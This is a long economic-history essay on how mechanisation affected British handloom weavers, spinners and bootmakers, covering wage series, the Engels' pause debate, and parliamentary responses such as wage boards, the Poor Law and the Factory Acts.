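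Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, according to a series that the statistician G. H. Wood compiled in 1910 and that Acemoglu and Johnson use. Pay in the cotton factories hardly moved between 1806 and 1820, from 121 pence to 124, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat in the years 1797 to 1804, and 103 pounds in 1818 to 1825.

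Evidence from such inquiries calls for some caution, because Parliament held them after weavers had petitioned for help, and the witnesses had reason to make things sound bad. But the Hammonds found similar reports from people who had no sympathy with the weavers. The weekly figures may understate the decline, because weavers in the good years are supposed to have worked four days a week, and by the 1830s people commonly described them as working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

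Most of the fall in weavers' pay in Wood's series came before 1820, too early for the power loom to explain it. Overcrowding explains more of the fall, since the number of weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 while pay fell by more than half.

The way merchants paid for weaving made this worse. A weaver in effect received whatever remained of the cloth's price after the merchant had paid for the yarn and covered his own costs. In Allen's figures for 1800 to 1817, a standard piece of printing cloth sold for about 300 pence and contained about 189 pence worth of yarn, leaving 111 pence for the weaver and the merchant. If the price fell by 10 per cent and the yarn cost the same, that remainder would fall by 27 per cent. A modest amount of cheap cloth, from power looms or from other weavers working longer hours, could therefore sharply reduce all weavers' pay, and from the 1820s power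 looms supplied a great deal of it.

### How high pay brought in the power loom

Allen argues that the weavers' good years led to their ruin. His argument depends on the power loom's break-even speed, at which a piece woven in a mill cost the same as one woven by hand. The mill, its engine and its workers cost much the same each week however fast the looms ran, so a faster loom made each piece cheaper.

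Allen calculated it for a mill with 100 looms, using costs that John Lyons had collected for his 1977 doctoral thesis. The building, engine and machinery cost about £4,500. Allen added 15 per cent of that sum a year as a return on the investment and another 10 per cent for wear. He measured speed in picks (throws of the shuttle) a minute, averaged over the working day.

A loom used with the machine that stiffened the warp with flour paste broke even at 33 picks a minute when cloth sold for 300 pence a piece. Horrocks's loom of 1802 averaged 35. Without the stiffening machine, his cloth would have cost 320 pence a piece to make, and Allen estimates that he would have needed about seven more years of improvements to break even.

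Allen then asked what would have happened if the weavers had never had their good years and had gone on earning 70 per cent of a labourer's wage. Handmade cloth would have cost 245 pence a piece instead of 300, and the power loom would have had to run at about 70 picks a minute to match that cost. Looms reached that speed only shortly before Roberts's improvements of 1822.

A price cut of less than a fifth more than doubles the speed required, because yarn takes up so much of the price. Allen's two results fit a simple formula,

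v = 3,430 / (P − 196),

where v is the break-even speed and P is the price of handmade cloth in pence. The 196 pence is roughly what each piece costs the mill in yarn and other materials at any speed. At 300 pence, 104 pence are left to pay for the mill and its workers, and v is 33. At 245 pence only 49 are left, and v is 70.

The close match between 33 and 35, which Allen treats as evidence for his model, is partly luck, because the model cannot be accurate to within 3 per cent. If handmade cloth had sold for 290 pence, the same formula would give a break-even speed of about 36, and Horrocks's loom would have fallen just short. The gap between 33 and 70 is much more reliable, because no small error in the prices would remove it.

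High pay also does not explain why work on the power loom began. Cartwright started in 1784, inspired by mechanical figures that could play music, and weavers' pay did not surge until the late 1790s. High pay does help explain why a slow, crude loom could be profitable in 1803. Mills using the looms then had a reason to improve them, and the improvements made power weaving cheaper than hand weaving even after weavers' pay had collapsed. Allen doubts that anyone would have paid to develop the loom to 70 picks a minute without earning money from it along the way. If no one had, the loom might never have come into use, or would have come much later.

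This case is awkward for the follow-up view. Spinning machines did create well-paid work in the next stage of production, as that view predicts, but most of the men who gained were not from the families that had lost out, and their gains lasted about a generation at most.

### The linen weavers of Ulster

Allen uses Ulster, in the north of Ireland, as a comparison. It had a large linen industry, close trading links with Britain and the same access to machinery. A power loom built for cotton could weave linen with small changes, mainly a stronger frame and a vibrating roller to reduce the strain on linen yarn, which stretches less than cotton. Yet in the 1840s, when the power loom had nearly replaced hand weaving in Lancashire, Ulster weavers still made linen by hand.

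Allen argues that Irish labour was too cheap to be worth replacing. The Famine of the 1840s then killed or drove abroad a large part of the population, wages rose in the 1850s, and the linen manufacturers began to install power looms. William Charley gave the same reason in 1862, writing that people had thought a power loom could hardly do the job more cheaply than a man who would work a handloom for a shilling a day.

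This supports the link between wages and machines. But a shilling a day comes to 72 pence for a six-day week, almost exactly what a Lancashire handloom weaver earned in 1830. Low pay did not protect the Lancashire weavers, so something else must have protected the Irish ones. Linen may have been harder to weave by machine than Allen allows. He cites the historian K. James, who found that manufacturers adopted the power loom slowly even after the Famine because they still had technical problems to solve. Lancashire mills also had a generation's practice with cotton, because the weavers' earlier high pay had encouraged them to mechanise.

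Economists have also disagreed about when power weaving became cheaper than hand weaving in Lancashire. Nicholas von Tunzelmann argued in 1978 that one common cotton cloth was still as cheap to weave by hand as by power in the mid-1830s, and that power weaving became cheaper only when better steam engines cut the cost of power in the 1840s. Lyons objected that von Tunzelmann had assumed one loom per weaver when mills were using two. Allen calculated that the power looms of the mid-1830s were fast enough to be cheaper with either one or two looms per weaver. Even so, a handloom weaver earning 75 pence a week could keep selling cloth for some time by accepting a lower price, and many did.

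### Why they stayed

Most handloom weavers had no factory jobs to go to, although the historian David Landes, like Hobsbawm, thought they stayed at home because they disliked factory discipline. He wrote of their "obstinacy and tenacity". In 1820 power-loom factories employed about 11,000 people, against 240,000 handloom weavers. The whole factory side of the cotton trade added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, fewer than handloom weaving did.

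Since the mills preferred women and children, a handloom weaver who applied had little chance of a job. By Allen's figures, a power-loom weaver earned about 11 shillings (132 pence) a week in 1818. Two years later the average handloom weaver was earning 99 pence, so a man could have earned more at a power loom if employers had not regarded it as a woman's job. Farm work was not much of an alternative either. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that enclosure had left less common land to fall back on.

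Families also kept people at the loom. In a household that wove together, a son or daughter could leave for a mill without much trouble, but if the father left for labouring work elsewhere, the others might lose their income. He also had fewer options as he got older. Mill managers who answered a government survey in 1833 regarded childhood mill work as important training for factory work, which a weaver of forty could no longer get. Young people with that experience earned significantly more than newcomers without it.

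Weavers responded to lower piece rates by working longer, which put more cloth on the market and helped push rates down again. The slump of 1825 to 1827 was the worst period for many of them. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, a history of the 1826 rising, concludes that the weavers' way of life in east Lancashire never fully recovered. According to the historian Duncan Bythell, people left handloom weaving only slowly until factory work in the cotton districts expanded greatly from the 1820s.

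### One generation or two?

Mokyr and colleagues called the weavers' hardship largely a one-generation affair, and Allen's figures can be used to check this. If the trade had shrunk only because young people stopped joining it after 1832, and that year's 227,000 weavers were spread evenly over a forty-year working life, about a third would have retired by 1845, leaving some 150,000. In fact only 60,000 remained. Some of the missing weavers had died young, but tens of thousands must have left for other work or for none while still of working age.

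Many handloom weavers probably found places in the mills. The number of power looms doubled between 1835 and 1845, and at two looms to a weaver that meant nearly 60,000 more weaving jobs, besides the work of preparing yarn and looking after machines. Women and children, who had also worked in handloom weaving, could move into the mills more easily than the men. The optimistic account is right to this extent, since the mills eventually hired some of the people whose jobs they had destroyed, and more of their children.

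It took a long time, however. A boy who started weaving at fifteen in 1800, when pay was high, was thirty-five in 1820, when pay had fallen to 99 pence a week, and forty-five in 1830, when it had fallen to 75. Thousands more became weavers after pay had begun to fall. One who started at fifteen in 1815 was only forty-five in 1845, by which time most of the work had gone. Counted from the first fall in pay, the damage covered the working lives of at least two groups of recruits, although a family whose children went into a mill in the 1830s might fairly say that it lasted one generation.

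The evidence for the claim also comes from a favourable place. Mokyr and colleagues relied on Lyons's 1989 study of weaving families in Lancashire, who lived among the growing cotton mills. They also mention emigration to North America, which became easier after 1840. By then weavers' pay had been very low for twenty years, and a family living on 6 shillings a week would have found it hard to save for the passage. Emigration can explain how some people escaped poverty, but it came too late to help most of those whose pay had collapsed before 1830.

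The claim that the harm lasted only one generation is wrong for the spinners. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier version of Schneider's article, finds that the effects on women and their households began in the 1780s and continued until at least the mid-1830s. A girl who was ten when the work began to disappear would have been about sixty by then, and might have had grown-up granddaughters in the same village. These women could not move into the next stage of production because it was in another county. *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work* (Humphries and Schneider, 2021) concludes that only a small minority of spinners found work in the factories.

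Humphries and Schneider argue that women lost their spinning work before men's wages had risen much, so families came to depend on husbands who could not yet support them, and many needed help from the parish. Some economists think wives chose to give up paid work because their husbands were earning more and the family preferred to have them at home, but a voluntary change would probably not have left so many people destitute.

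Schneider suggests that the loss of spinning work was also an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. This is much harder to establish, because so much else affected women's work in those 150 years. The evidence for the early effects is stronger. Parishes that wrote to the Poor Law Commission in the 1830s still described the wages that spinning had once brought in, and women who could find nothing to replace them.

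## When new work and higher pay reached workers in general

Most British workers never lost a trade to a machine. A good way to test whether inventions or institutions repaired the harm is to look at when these workers' pay began to rise and what had changed by then.

### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, a German mill owner's son who had worked in Manchester, wrote in 1845 that English industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Robert Allen thought Engels was largely right about the decades he had in mind. Allen (2009) used the name "Engels' pause" for the period before about 1840, when British workers produced much more but earned little more. By his figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

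The worst period was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and real wages did not grow. Wages then rose by 0.86 per cent a year until 1860, still more slowly than output. They grew faster only after 1860. Meanwhile, the rate of profit rose from near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth.

Carl Benedikt Frey and others quote these figures when they write about automation, but the figures exaggerate the gap between output and pay. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reworked Allen's calculation and found that his method gives a 39 per cent rise in output per worker. The 12 per cent rise in wages comes from an index by Charles Feinstein, and Allen's own price index gives 18 per cent. On the corrected figures, output per worker grew about twice as fast as pay,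 rather than nearly four times as fast.

### The price of bread

Other historians think that workers did much better than this. The estimates below are for the whole country.

| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Rise in real wages, 1815–51 |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 21% |
| Allen | 18% | 25% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | not given |
| Clark | 46.5% | 51% |

If Gregory Clark's series is right, real wages grew faster than output and there was no pause. Clark and Feinstein have very similar figures for money wages, and Allen adopted Feinstein's. Acemoglu and Johnson explain in an appendix that the three disagree mainly about prices, especially the price of bread.

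Feinstein gave bread and flour about 30 per cent of a working family's spending. In 2005 Clark gave them 18.5 per cent, partly because he used a budget that Jacob Vanderlint had printed in a political pamphlet in 1734, but he has since moved to about 30 per cent. Their estimates still differ on the price of bread. Bread was cheap relative to wheat in the 1770s and 1780s, and Clark takes this as a sign that bakers were selling poorer loaves. He therefore replaces the recorded price of bread with an estimate, based on the price of wheat, of what a good loaf should have cost. This makes bread more expensive at the start of the period, so prices rise less afterwards and wages seem to buy more.

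Allen replied that the recorded prices are for a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. He attributed the cheap bread to millers becoming more efficient and competitive, and to a 1757 reform that ended a system in which magistrates set bakers generous margins. Clark answered that bread prices still do not follow the cost of the ingredients, even after allowing for bakers' other costs. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, who has the better evidence on this point because he uses actual prices for a known loaf, while Clark infers what the prices should have been. Clark did better on rents, where Allen adopted his figures.

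The measured rise in real wages depends almost as much on the choice of years as on the choice of index. In Allen's series, real wages rose by 14 per cent between 1770 and 1830, which looks like stagnation, but by 49 per cent between 1770 and 1850, which is a respectable gain.

The estimates agree more than the table suggests. Real wages rose little, if at all, until well into the 1810s on Clark's figures, and until the middle or late 1820s on Feinstein's and Allen's. Nearly everyone accepts that wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. Even Mokyr found in 1988 that consumption grew between about 1815 and 1849, though by less than half a per cent a year and mostly towards the end.

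Flat wages in this period should be compared with the fall that population growth would otherwise have caused. The British population grew by 0.36 per cent a year before 1770 and by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820. In earlier centuries, growth that fast would have driven wages down. Crafts estimates that it would have cut them by about 25 per cent by 1820, but they rose by nearly 12 per cent. This is perhaps the best point in favour of the early machines, although it did not make up for the weavers' losses.

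### Dear bread and cheap cloth

Crafts also asked who received the gains that workers missed. Suppose a weaver earns 20 shillings a week and spends it on bread. If the price of cloth falls by a quarter and the price of bread stays the same, his wage buys no more bread than before, but his employer must sell a third more cloth to pay it. The wage has therefore risen when measured in cloth, though not in bread.

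Economists call the second measure the real product wage. To calculate it for the whole country, Crafts divided money wages by the average price of everything Britain produced. His rounded results follow, with 1770 set to 100.

| Year | Output per worker | Wages in terms of what workers bought | Wages in terms of what Britain produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
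| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 |

By 1830 the figures in the last column had caught up with output per worker, so on these figures labour's share of national income did not fall in the early nineteenth century. Crafts puts that share at 56 per cent in 1800 and 59 per cent in 1840, whereas Allen's 2009 paper had it falling from 56 to 49 per cent. Allen's own later estimate, from contemporary tables of the social classes, is 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Profits did take a larger share, but Crafts finds that the increase came out of the landlords' share.

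If this is right, employers as a class were not keeping a growing share of what workers made, and a national trade union movement in 1830 would have had less to claim than Engels supposed. Much of the gain from the machines went to foreign buyers through cheap exports. Workers at home gained something from cheap cloth, but clothing was only about 8 per cent of a working family's budget in Allen's index, so halving the price of clothes would have cut the cost of living by 4 per cent. This seriously limits the argument that machines compensate workers by making goods cheaper, at least when the goods are textiles and the workers spend most of their money on food.

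### North and south

A national average can also hide large differences between places. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) found that between the 1760s and the 1830s real wages rose sharply in England's industrial north and fell in the south, which had been richer. According to the 2020 working paper of the same title, money wages rose by 80 to 90 per cent in the industrialising counties and by 15 to 25 per cent in the farming ones, while prices rose by about 50 per cent. A labourer in an industrial county could therefore buy 20 to 27 per cent more than his grandfather, and one in a farming county 17 to 23 per cent less.

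Kelly and colleagues used farm labourers' pay to represent unskilled pay in general, and they used Clark's prices. The choice of prices matters less here than elsewhere. When Acemoglu and Johnson recalculated the national figure for 1770 to 1833, they got a rise of 13 per cent with Clark's prices and 8 per cent with Allen's.

The rise in northern farm pay is hard to reconcile with the view that institutions brought the first gains. Farm labourers in Lancashire had no votes and almost no unions, yet their pay rose, presumably because farmers had to compete with mills, mines and building sites. Over the same years, nearby handloom weavers were losing most of their income. The fall in southern pay also counts against the idea that invention makes up for the harm to the people it displaces, since many of the counties where pay fell had lost their spinning and woollen cloth industries. People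 did move, and Lancashire's population more than quadrupled between 1761 and 1831, but too few moved to even out wages between regions.

The flat national average wage still shows how little workers as a whole had gained, and higher pay in Lancashire did not help a family in Wiltshire. Kelly and colleagues go too far when they call the flat average a statistical artefact.

### What had changed by the 1840s

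In Allen's wage series, as Crafts reports it, real pay rose by 11 per cent in the 1830s, 17 per cent in the 1840s and 4 per cent in the 1850s.

Cheaper food, the simplest explanation for the rise in wages, was not its main cause. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars kept bread expensive until 1815, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. But wages were already rising in the 1830s. In the 1840s they rose about as much relative to the prices of what Britain produced as relative to the prices of what workers bought. If cheaper food had been the main cause, they would have risen more by the second measure. American grain began arriving in large quantities only after 1870, too late to start the rise, though it probably helps to explain why wages then grew faster than output.

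Allen's own explanation is that capital had to catch up with technology. In his model, employers could not easily use buildings and machines in place of people, or the reverse. Every new worker in a growing town needed a house, a street and a place in a workshop. He put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, so if wages rose by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, employers would use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker. After 1800 new techniques made each worker more productive, but there was not enough capital to match. The owners of scarce capital earned high profits, and wages stagnated.

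High profits then cured the shortage. Workers saved almost nothing, so landlords and capitalists did the saving, and Allen estimated how much from the record of investment:

investment as a share of income = 0.138 × (share of rents) + 0.196 × (share of profits).

With Allen's own figures for rents and profits, this gives an investment rate of about 7 per cent in 1770 and 9 per cent in 1840. Investment eventually grew fast enough to match the new techniques, and wages then rose with output. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause in wage growth almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to house and equip a growing population. He had fitted the model to the shares of income in 1770 and 1860, yet it placed the upturn in wages at about the right date in between.

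Crafts' revisions weaken this account. If profits rose mostly at the expense of rents, the same formula gives an investment rate of 6.4 per cent in 1770 and 7.3 per cent in 1840, less than half the increase. Allen would then need another reason for the extra investment. He already acknowledges one, railway building, which he credits for a burst of investment in the 1840s that his model misses.

Railways are also the main example for those who credit new kinds of work with raising pay. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, but Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks were not widespread until after about 1850, which is late to explain a rise in pay that began in the 1830s. Steam's overall effect on productivity also came late. Crafts estimates that steam power added 0.02 per cent a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, 0.2 per cent a year between 1830 and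 1850, and 0.41 per cent a year between 1850 and 1870.

Engineering began earlier. Arkwright's water frame needed accurate metal rollers and gears, and from the 1770s mill owners advertised for smiths, watchmakers and toolmakers. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained from London that the cotton trade had taken many of the best clockmakers. By the 1820s Manchester was the world centre for machine tools, and it later built locomotives. Textile machines had directly created this new work, but it went to the small number of men trained in metalwork. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of workers.

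Crafts cites figures showing that the number of families in office and other lower-middle-class work rose from 253,000 in 1798 (8.6 per cent of all families) to 649,000 in 1846 (15.4 per cent). Some of these families must have been doing kinds of work that already existed, but the group grew during the period when machines were displacing textile workers.

Allen (2016), in *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions*, offers a further reason for the delay. Britain had built up a huge number of hand trades by the eighteenth century, and he argues that average wages could not rise until machines had finished destroying them. The dates fit very well, because the number of handloom weavers collapsed between 1835 and 1845, just as average pay took off. But the cotton weavers alone were too few to explain the rise. There were 227,000 of them in 1832, and the country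 already had some 4.7 million working people in 1801. If the weavers had all earned half the average wage and then moved to average jobs, the national average would have risen by about 2.5 per cent. Allen's explanation also covers the other hand trades, so it depends on how many of those were disappearing at the same time.

Parliament gave the vote to large numbers of working men in the towns only in 1867, and gave unions secure legal status only in 1871. Wages had by then been rising for thirty years, so the first gains owed little to votes or unions and more to investment and to employers competing for labour. Unions are harder to rule out as a cause after 1860, when real wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year and output per worker by 1.03 per cent. Over forty years, that difference raised wages by about a quarter relative to output per worker. Bargaining power and American wheat, which made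 food cheaper, are both obvious explanations. Allen's model includes neither and still has labour's share of income rising in those decades, though it fits them less well than the earlier ones.

Higher pay was slower to reach cotton mill workers than workers in the rest of the country. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages in the cotton mills rose little between about 1820 and 1850, although cotton was Britain's most modern industry. In Lancashire, competition for labour raised farmhands' pay sooner than mill hands' pay. Former weavers' families looking for work may have kept mill pay down, or mill workers may have needed to organise to get more.

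### The bootmakers

By the second half of the nineteenth century, people had more other work to go to, and machines were still taking over old trades. In *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, the economic historian Hillary Vipond (2024) followed one of these trades, English bootmaking, through the censuses from 1851 to 1911.

Bootmaking was one of the largest occupations in the country, with about 220,000 workers in 1851. In 1852 the American firm Singer brought out a machine that could sew leather uppers, which workers known as binders had sewn by hand. English unions kept it out in 1855, but employers were using it by 1858. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, thousands of workers in at least one district stayed on strike for more than a year, and workers with the new technology could make more than four times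 as much as those without it. Faster stitching then put pressure on employers to speed up the other stages.

Official categories would have hidden most of what followed, since a man who made a whole boot by hand and a man who riveted soles in a factory were both classed as bootmakers. But the census also recorded people's own descriptions of their work. Vipond used machine learning to sort these descriptions by task, in records covering 180 million individuals across all industries. She chose a set of tasks for each industry that covered at least 95 per cent of its workers, as she describes in *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, an article for the Economic History Society.

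She found that 152,000 craft jobs in bootmaking disappeared and 144,000 new jobs replaced them. Machinists and riveters replaced binders and cordwainers, who made shoes by hand, and the larger firms also hired foremen and clerks. The trade had about 213,000 workers in 1911, nearly as many as sixty years earlier. England's population had roughly doubled by then, so bootmaking had become a much smaller part of the economy, but people bought enough extra boots to keep employment in the trade nearly steady.

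Every county lost craft jobs, while nearly half the new jobs went to Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. A similar shift in spinning had caused distress in the villages. But by linking individuals' records from one census to the next, Vipond found that men who were already bootmakers rarely lost their trade. The craft shrank mainly because young men stopped going into it.

This was possible because the change was slow. If working lives last forty years and nobody new joins, retirement alone removes two-thirds of a trade in about 27 years. Bootmaking took sixty years to lose roughly that proportion of its craft jobs, so the older men had work until they retired, and there was room for a few recruits. Cotton handloom weaving lost the same proportion of its workers in the ten years after 1835, far too fast for retirement to explain. Hand spinners of cotton were in a similar position, and their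 work lost much more of its value than the bootmakers' did, because the mules saved nearly all of the labour and the bootmakers' machines saved perhaps three-quarters.

The result is less certain for women. Early in the project, Vipond (2020) reported that nearly every county lost 90 per cent of its binders, while the new sewing machinists worked mainly in the two bootmaking counties. She made a preliminary estimate that about 30,000 women had become technologically unemployed. The thesis replaces those figures and finds that displacement was rare, though most firmly for men. Women are harder to trace between censuses because most changed their surname when they married. A binder sewing uppers in a Suffolk village, much like a hand spinner there seventy years earlier, had work sent to her from outside and no factory within reach.

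Slow change protected the older bootmakers by closing the craft to their sons. How much this harmed the sons depended on what other work they could find. A boy who turned away from bootmaking in 1880 could look for work on the railways, in an engineering shop or in an office. When spinning failed in the 1790s, a village girl who would have learned it from her mother had far fewer alternatives.

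## What laws, unions and poor relief did for textile workers

Laws and unions did little to start the general rise in British wages, but they could still have helped textile workers by limiting hours, feeding the unemployed, or winning a larger share of what the mills earned. By the 1830s the handloom weavers needed help more than anyone else in the trade, and Parliament and its commissioners spent most of seven years inquiring into their distress.

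### Wage boards for the handloom weavers

By 1827, MPs had learned that power looms were causing the handloom weavers' hardship. A report that year by the Select Committee on Emigration, reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (2017), describes the move from handloom to power loom as "gradual but certain". The committee's chairman, Robert Wilmot-Horton, wanted the state to help poor families settle in the colonies, but Parliament never adopted his scheme.

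In March 1834 an MP presented three petitions from Bolton. According to Hansard, 10,000 people had signed one, the magistrates and clergy another, and forty-five manufacturers the third. The petitioners suggested local boards for the trade, or any other remedy that would work. The manufacturers had their own reason to want boards, because employers who cut pay to the lowest level could undersell them.

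John Maxwell, a Scottish MP who had once considered a tax on machines, obtained a select committee in 1834 and again in 1835. A weaver told it that his weekly pay had fallen from 26 or 27 shillings in 1797 to 5s 6d, though he now worked two hours more a day. John Fielden, a cotton master and MP for Oldham, gave the committee a plan for boards, which the German history *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands* reprints. Maxwell then drafted a bill. Its supporters said it would let the respectable manufacturers set a rate of pay that the others would have to match. The arrangement was closer to a compulsory wage list than to a wage fixed by the state.

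Hansard's *Hand loom weavers* records the 1835 debate on whether Maxwell could introduce his minimum wage bill. Charles Poulett Thomson, President of the Board of Trade, pointed out that the committee had blamed machinery, war taxes, changes in the currency, exports of yarn and fierce competition, and asked how a minimum wage could remedy any of them. Joseph Hume, a radical, said that Parliament might force employers to pay 6s 6d instead of 5s 6d, but could not force the public to pay the difference.

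The free-trader John Bowring gave examples of fixed piece rates failing. Silk weavers in Spitalfields had received 4s 8d to 5s 3d for weaving a piece of bandanas when weavers in Manchester received 3s to 3s 6d, and much of the trade had left London. In Coventry, masters and men agreed a table of prices that, by one account, lasted less than a week. In Lyons, the prefect approved a tariff of piece rates in 1831, and many manufacturers stopped giving out work. The weavers rose and took the city, and the government dismissed the prefect and abandoned the tariff.

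These objections were strong for plain cotton, because power looms already wove most of it and a higher price for handwoven cloth would have sent more orders to the mills. They were weaker for fancy cloth and linen, which power looms could not yet weave well. Employers in those branches undercut one another, and a board covering the whole trade might have stopped them. Maxwell's opponents also had no good answer when he asked where the weavers should go. He said that the farming counties were already sending people away and that unions in other trades kept weavers out. Bowring replied that mills were recruiting farm workers to mind power looms, and that weavers would be better recruits because they were already half-trained.

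The Commons refused leave to introduce the bill by 129 votes to 41. Both of Manchester's MPs, Thomson and Mark Philips, spoke against it.

During the debate W. D. Gillon, another Scottish MP, suggested a grant instead. Parliament had recently voted £20 million to compensate slave-owners for the abolition of slavery, and he challenged Thomson to propose the same sum for the weavers, but nobody took up the idea. Maxwell had put the number of weavers at 500,000 in 1834, so each would have received £40, or nearly three years' pay at 5s 6d a week. A grant would have avoided the economic objections to the boards if Parliament had closed the list of claimants, since it would not have changed the price of cloth or encouraged anyone to take up weaving.

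In July 1837 Maxwell asked for a royal commission. According to Hansard, Thomson replied that another inquiry would raise false hopes, and Maxwell lost by 53 votes to 45. The government appointed a commission anyway. British History Online's *Office-Holders in Modern Britain* (1984) dates it from 1837 to 1841, but *The Industrial Revolution* gives 1839 as the start. In March 1838 Gillon complained in the Commons that only one commissioner had gone out to investigate.

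Nassau Senior, the economist who had criticised Ricardo on machinery, was one of the commissioners and wrote much of the final report. The commission declined to recommend regulating pay. It favoured free trade in corn and better schooling, and advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. Many had already left, and the number of cotton handloom weavers was collapsing.

W. E. Hickson, who worked for the commission, reported in 1840 that young men were finding better wages or leaving, and that the old deserved most pity. *The Industrial Revolution* defends the decision not to intervene by arguing that the trade was doomed. That is a reasonable argument against propping up the price of weaving, but not against a pension for weavers too old to start again.

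### Poor relief before and after 1834

Weavers could still apply to the parish for relief. Under the Old Poor Law of 1601, overseers in each parish taxed property to support people who could not maintain themselves (Boyer). The cost rose from £1.5 million in 1776 to £4.1 million in 1803 and £7.9 million in 1817, according to Greif and Iyigun's *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (2013). Prices and population also rose over those years. Relief per head in the 1780s was 7.5 times as high as in France, and about 11 per cent of the population received relief in 1803. Poor relief reached more of the people displaced by machines, including village spinners, than any other institution did.

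Relief usually went to people in their own homes. As the power loom spread, more weavers needed an allowance on top of their earnings. A witness quoted in *The Industrial Revolution* thought the system worked better for weavers than for farm labourers. Weavers worked by the piece at known prices, so the parish could base the allowance on what an industrious man would earn, and an idle man got no extra relief for earning less. But the allowance made it easier for merchants to cut weavers' pay, since ratepayers would make up part of the loss.

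The amounts were small. Fielden told the Commons in 1837 that 230 families in Marsden, near Colne in Lancashire, had 13½ pence per person a week, including parish relief. That would have bought about six pounds of bread, with nothing left for rent or fuel.

Parliament cut poor relief in 1834, the year it began to hear the weavers' evidence. Senior and the civil servant Edwin Chadwick wrote most of the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, which blamed allowances for making labourers idle and improvident. The Poor Law Amendment Act grouped parishes into poor law unions under a central commission. It aimed to offer able-bodied people relief only in a workhouse, in conditions worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. Officials met fierce opposition when they brought the system to Lancashire and Yorkshire from 1837. Fielden helped to lead the opposition in Todmorden, where he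 had his mills. Many northern unions went on paying people at home, but total spending on relief was still lower in 1853 than in 1834, although the population had grown.

The reformers who cut poor relief in 1834 expected the cuts to make the poor more productive. Parishes had varied greatly in their generosity before then, so Clark and Page, in *Welfare reform, 1834*, could look for the damage that generous relief was supposed to have done, and they found no evidence of it. Greif and Iyigun, however, find that from about the 1780s relief made the population grow faster, as Thomas Malthus had complained, which would tend to hold wages down.

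There is also evidence that relief protected children. In *Destined for Deprivation*, Horrell, Humphries and Voth (2001) found that children without fathers had less schooling and worse health, and so earned less as adults. They conclude that the Old Poor Law stopped this poverty from becoming permanent. An unemployed spinner's children were in a similar position, although her husband's wage usually gave them more to live on.

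### Relief, riots and patents

Some people at the time also saw relief as a way to prevent unrest while machines spread. Frederick Eden, whose survey of the poor recorded spinners' work, argued in 1797 that relief should soften the losses machines caused without hindering the use of machines.

Greif and Iyigun tested whether relief prevented unrest. They compared the local taxes that could pay for relief in 39 English counties, at six dates between 1685 and 1815, with the number of food riots in the years after each date. Up to 1814, a county whose relief per head was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between counties) had nearly 60 per cent fewer food riots. But between 1816 and 1830, counties with more relief had more riots.

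The reversal matters because it came in the years when the power loom ruined the weavers and the threshing machine provoked the Swing riots. Greif and Iyigun suggest that relief was by then adding to the population and so to poverty. Parishes may also have raised the most money where distress was worst, in which case the later figures are weak evidence of what relief did. The earlier result is limited too, because the taxes also paid for other local spending and food riots were usually about the price of bread. Protests over land and enclosure were more common where relief was higher, which suggests that relief did not calm every kind of grievance.

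*Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (Greif and Iyigun, 2012) added patents to the analysis, using 581 from three short periods between 1797 and 1820, taken from a journal that printed each inventor's home county. Counties with more relief per head had more patents. Greif and Iyigun suggest that people take more risks when failure will not leave them destitute, and that inventors expect less violence where the poor have something to live on. The second explanation has little support, since riots had no statistically significant effect on patents.

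The first part is hard to reconcile with the price of a patent, about £100 for England alone. Few people who could raise that sum were close to needing poor relief, though many inventors came from poor families and may have borrowed the money. Prosperous counties might also have produced more patents and raised more taxes, and Greif and Iyigun's rough measures of county wealth cannot fully rule this out.

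### Limits on the working day

The Factory Acts protected people who worked in the mills. Acts of 1802 and 1819 limited children's hours in cotton mills but left enforcement to local magistrates and visitors, and mill owners mostly ignored the limits. In 1833, after a campaign for a ten-hour day and a royal commission on factory children, Parliament passed the first Act with paid inspectors, four for the whole country.

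| Act | Children | Young people aged 13 to 17 | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | No work under 9, except in silk mills; then 9 hours a day | 12 hours | no limit |
| 1844 | From age 8, 6½ hours a day with 3 hours at school | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 1847 | no change | 11 hours, then 10 from May 1848 | 11 hours, then 10 from May 1848 |
| 1850 | no change | 10½ hours on weekdays, 60 a week | 10½ hours on weekdays, 60 a week |

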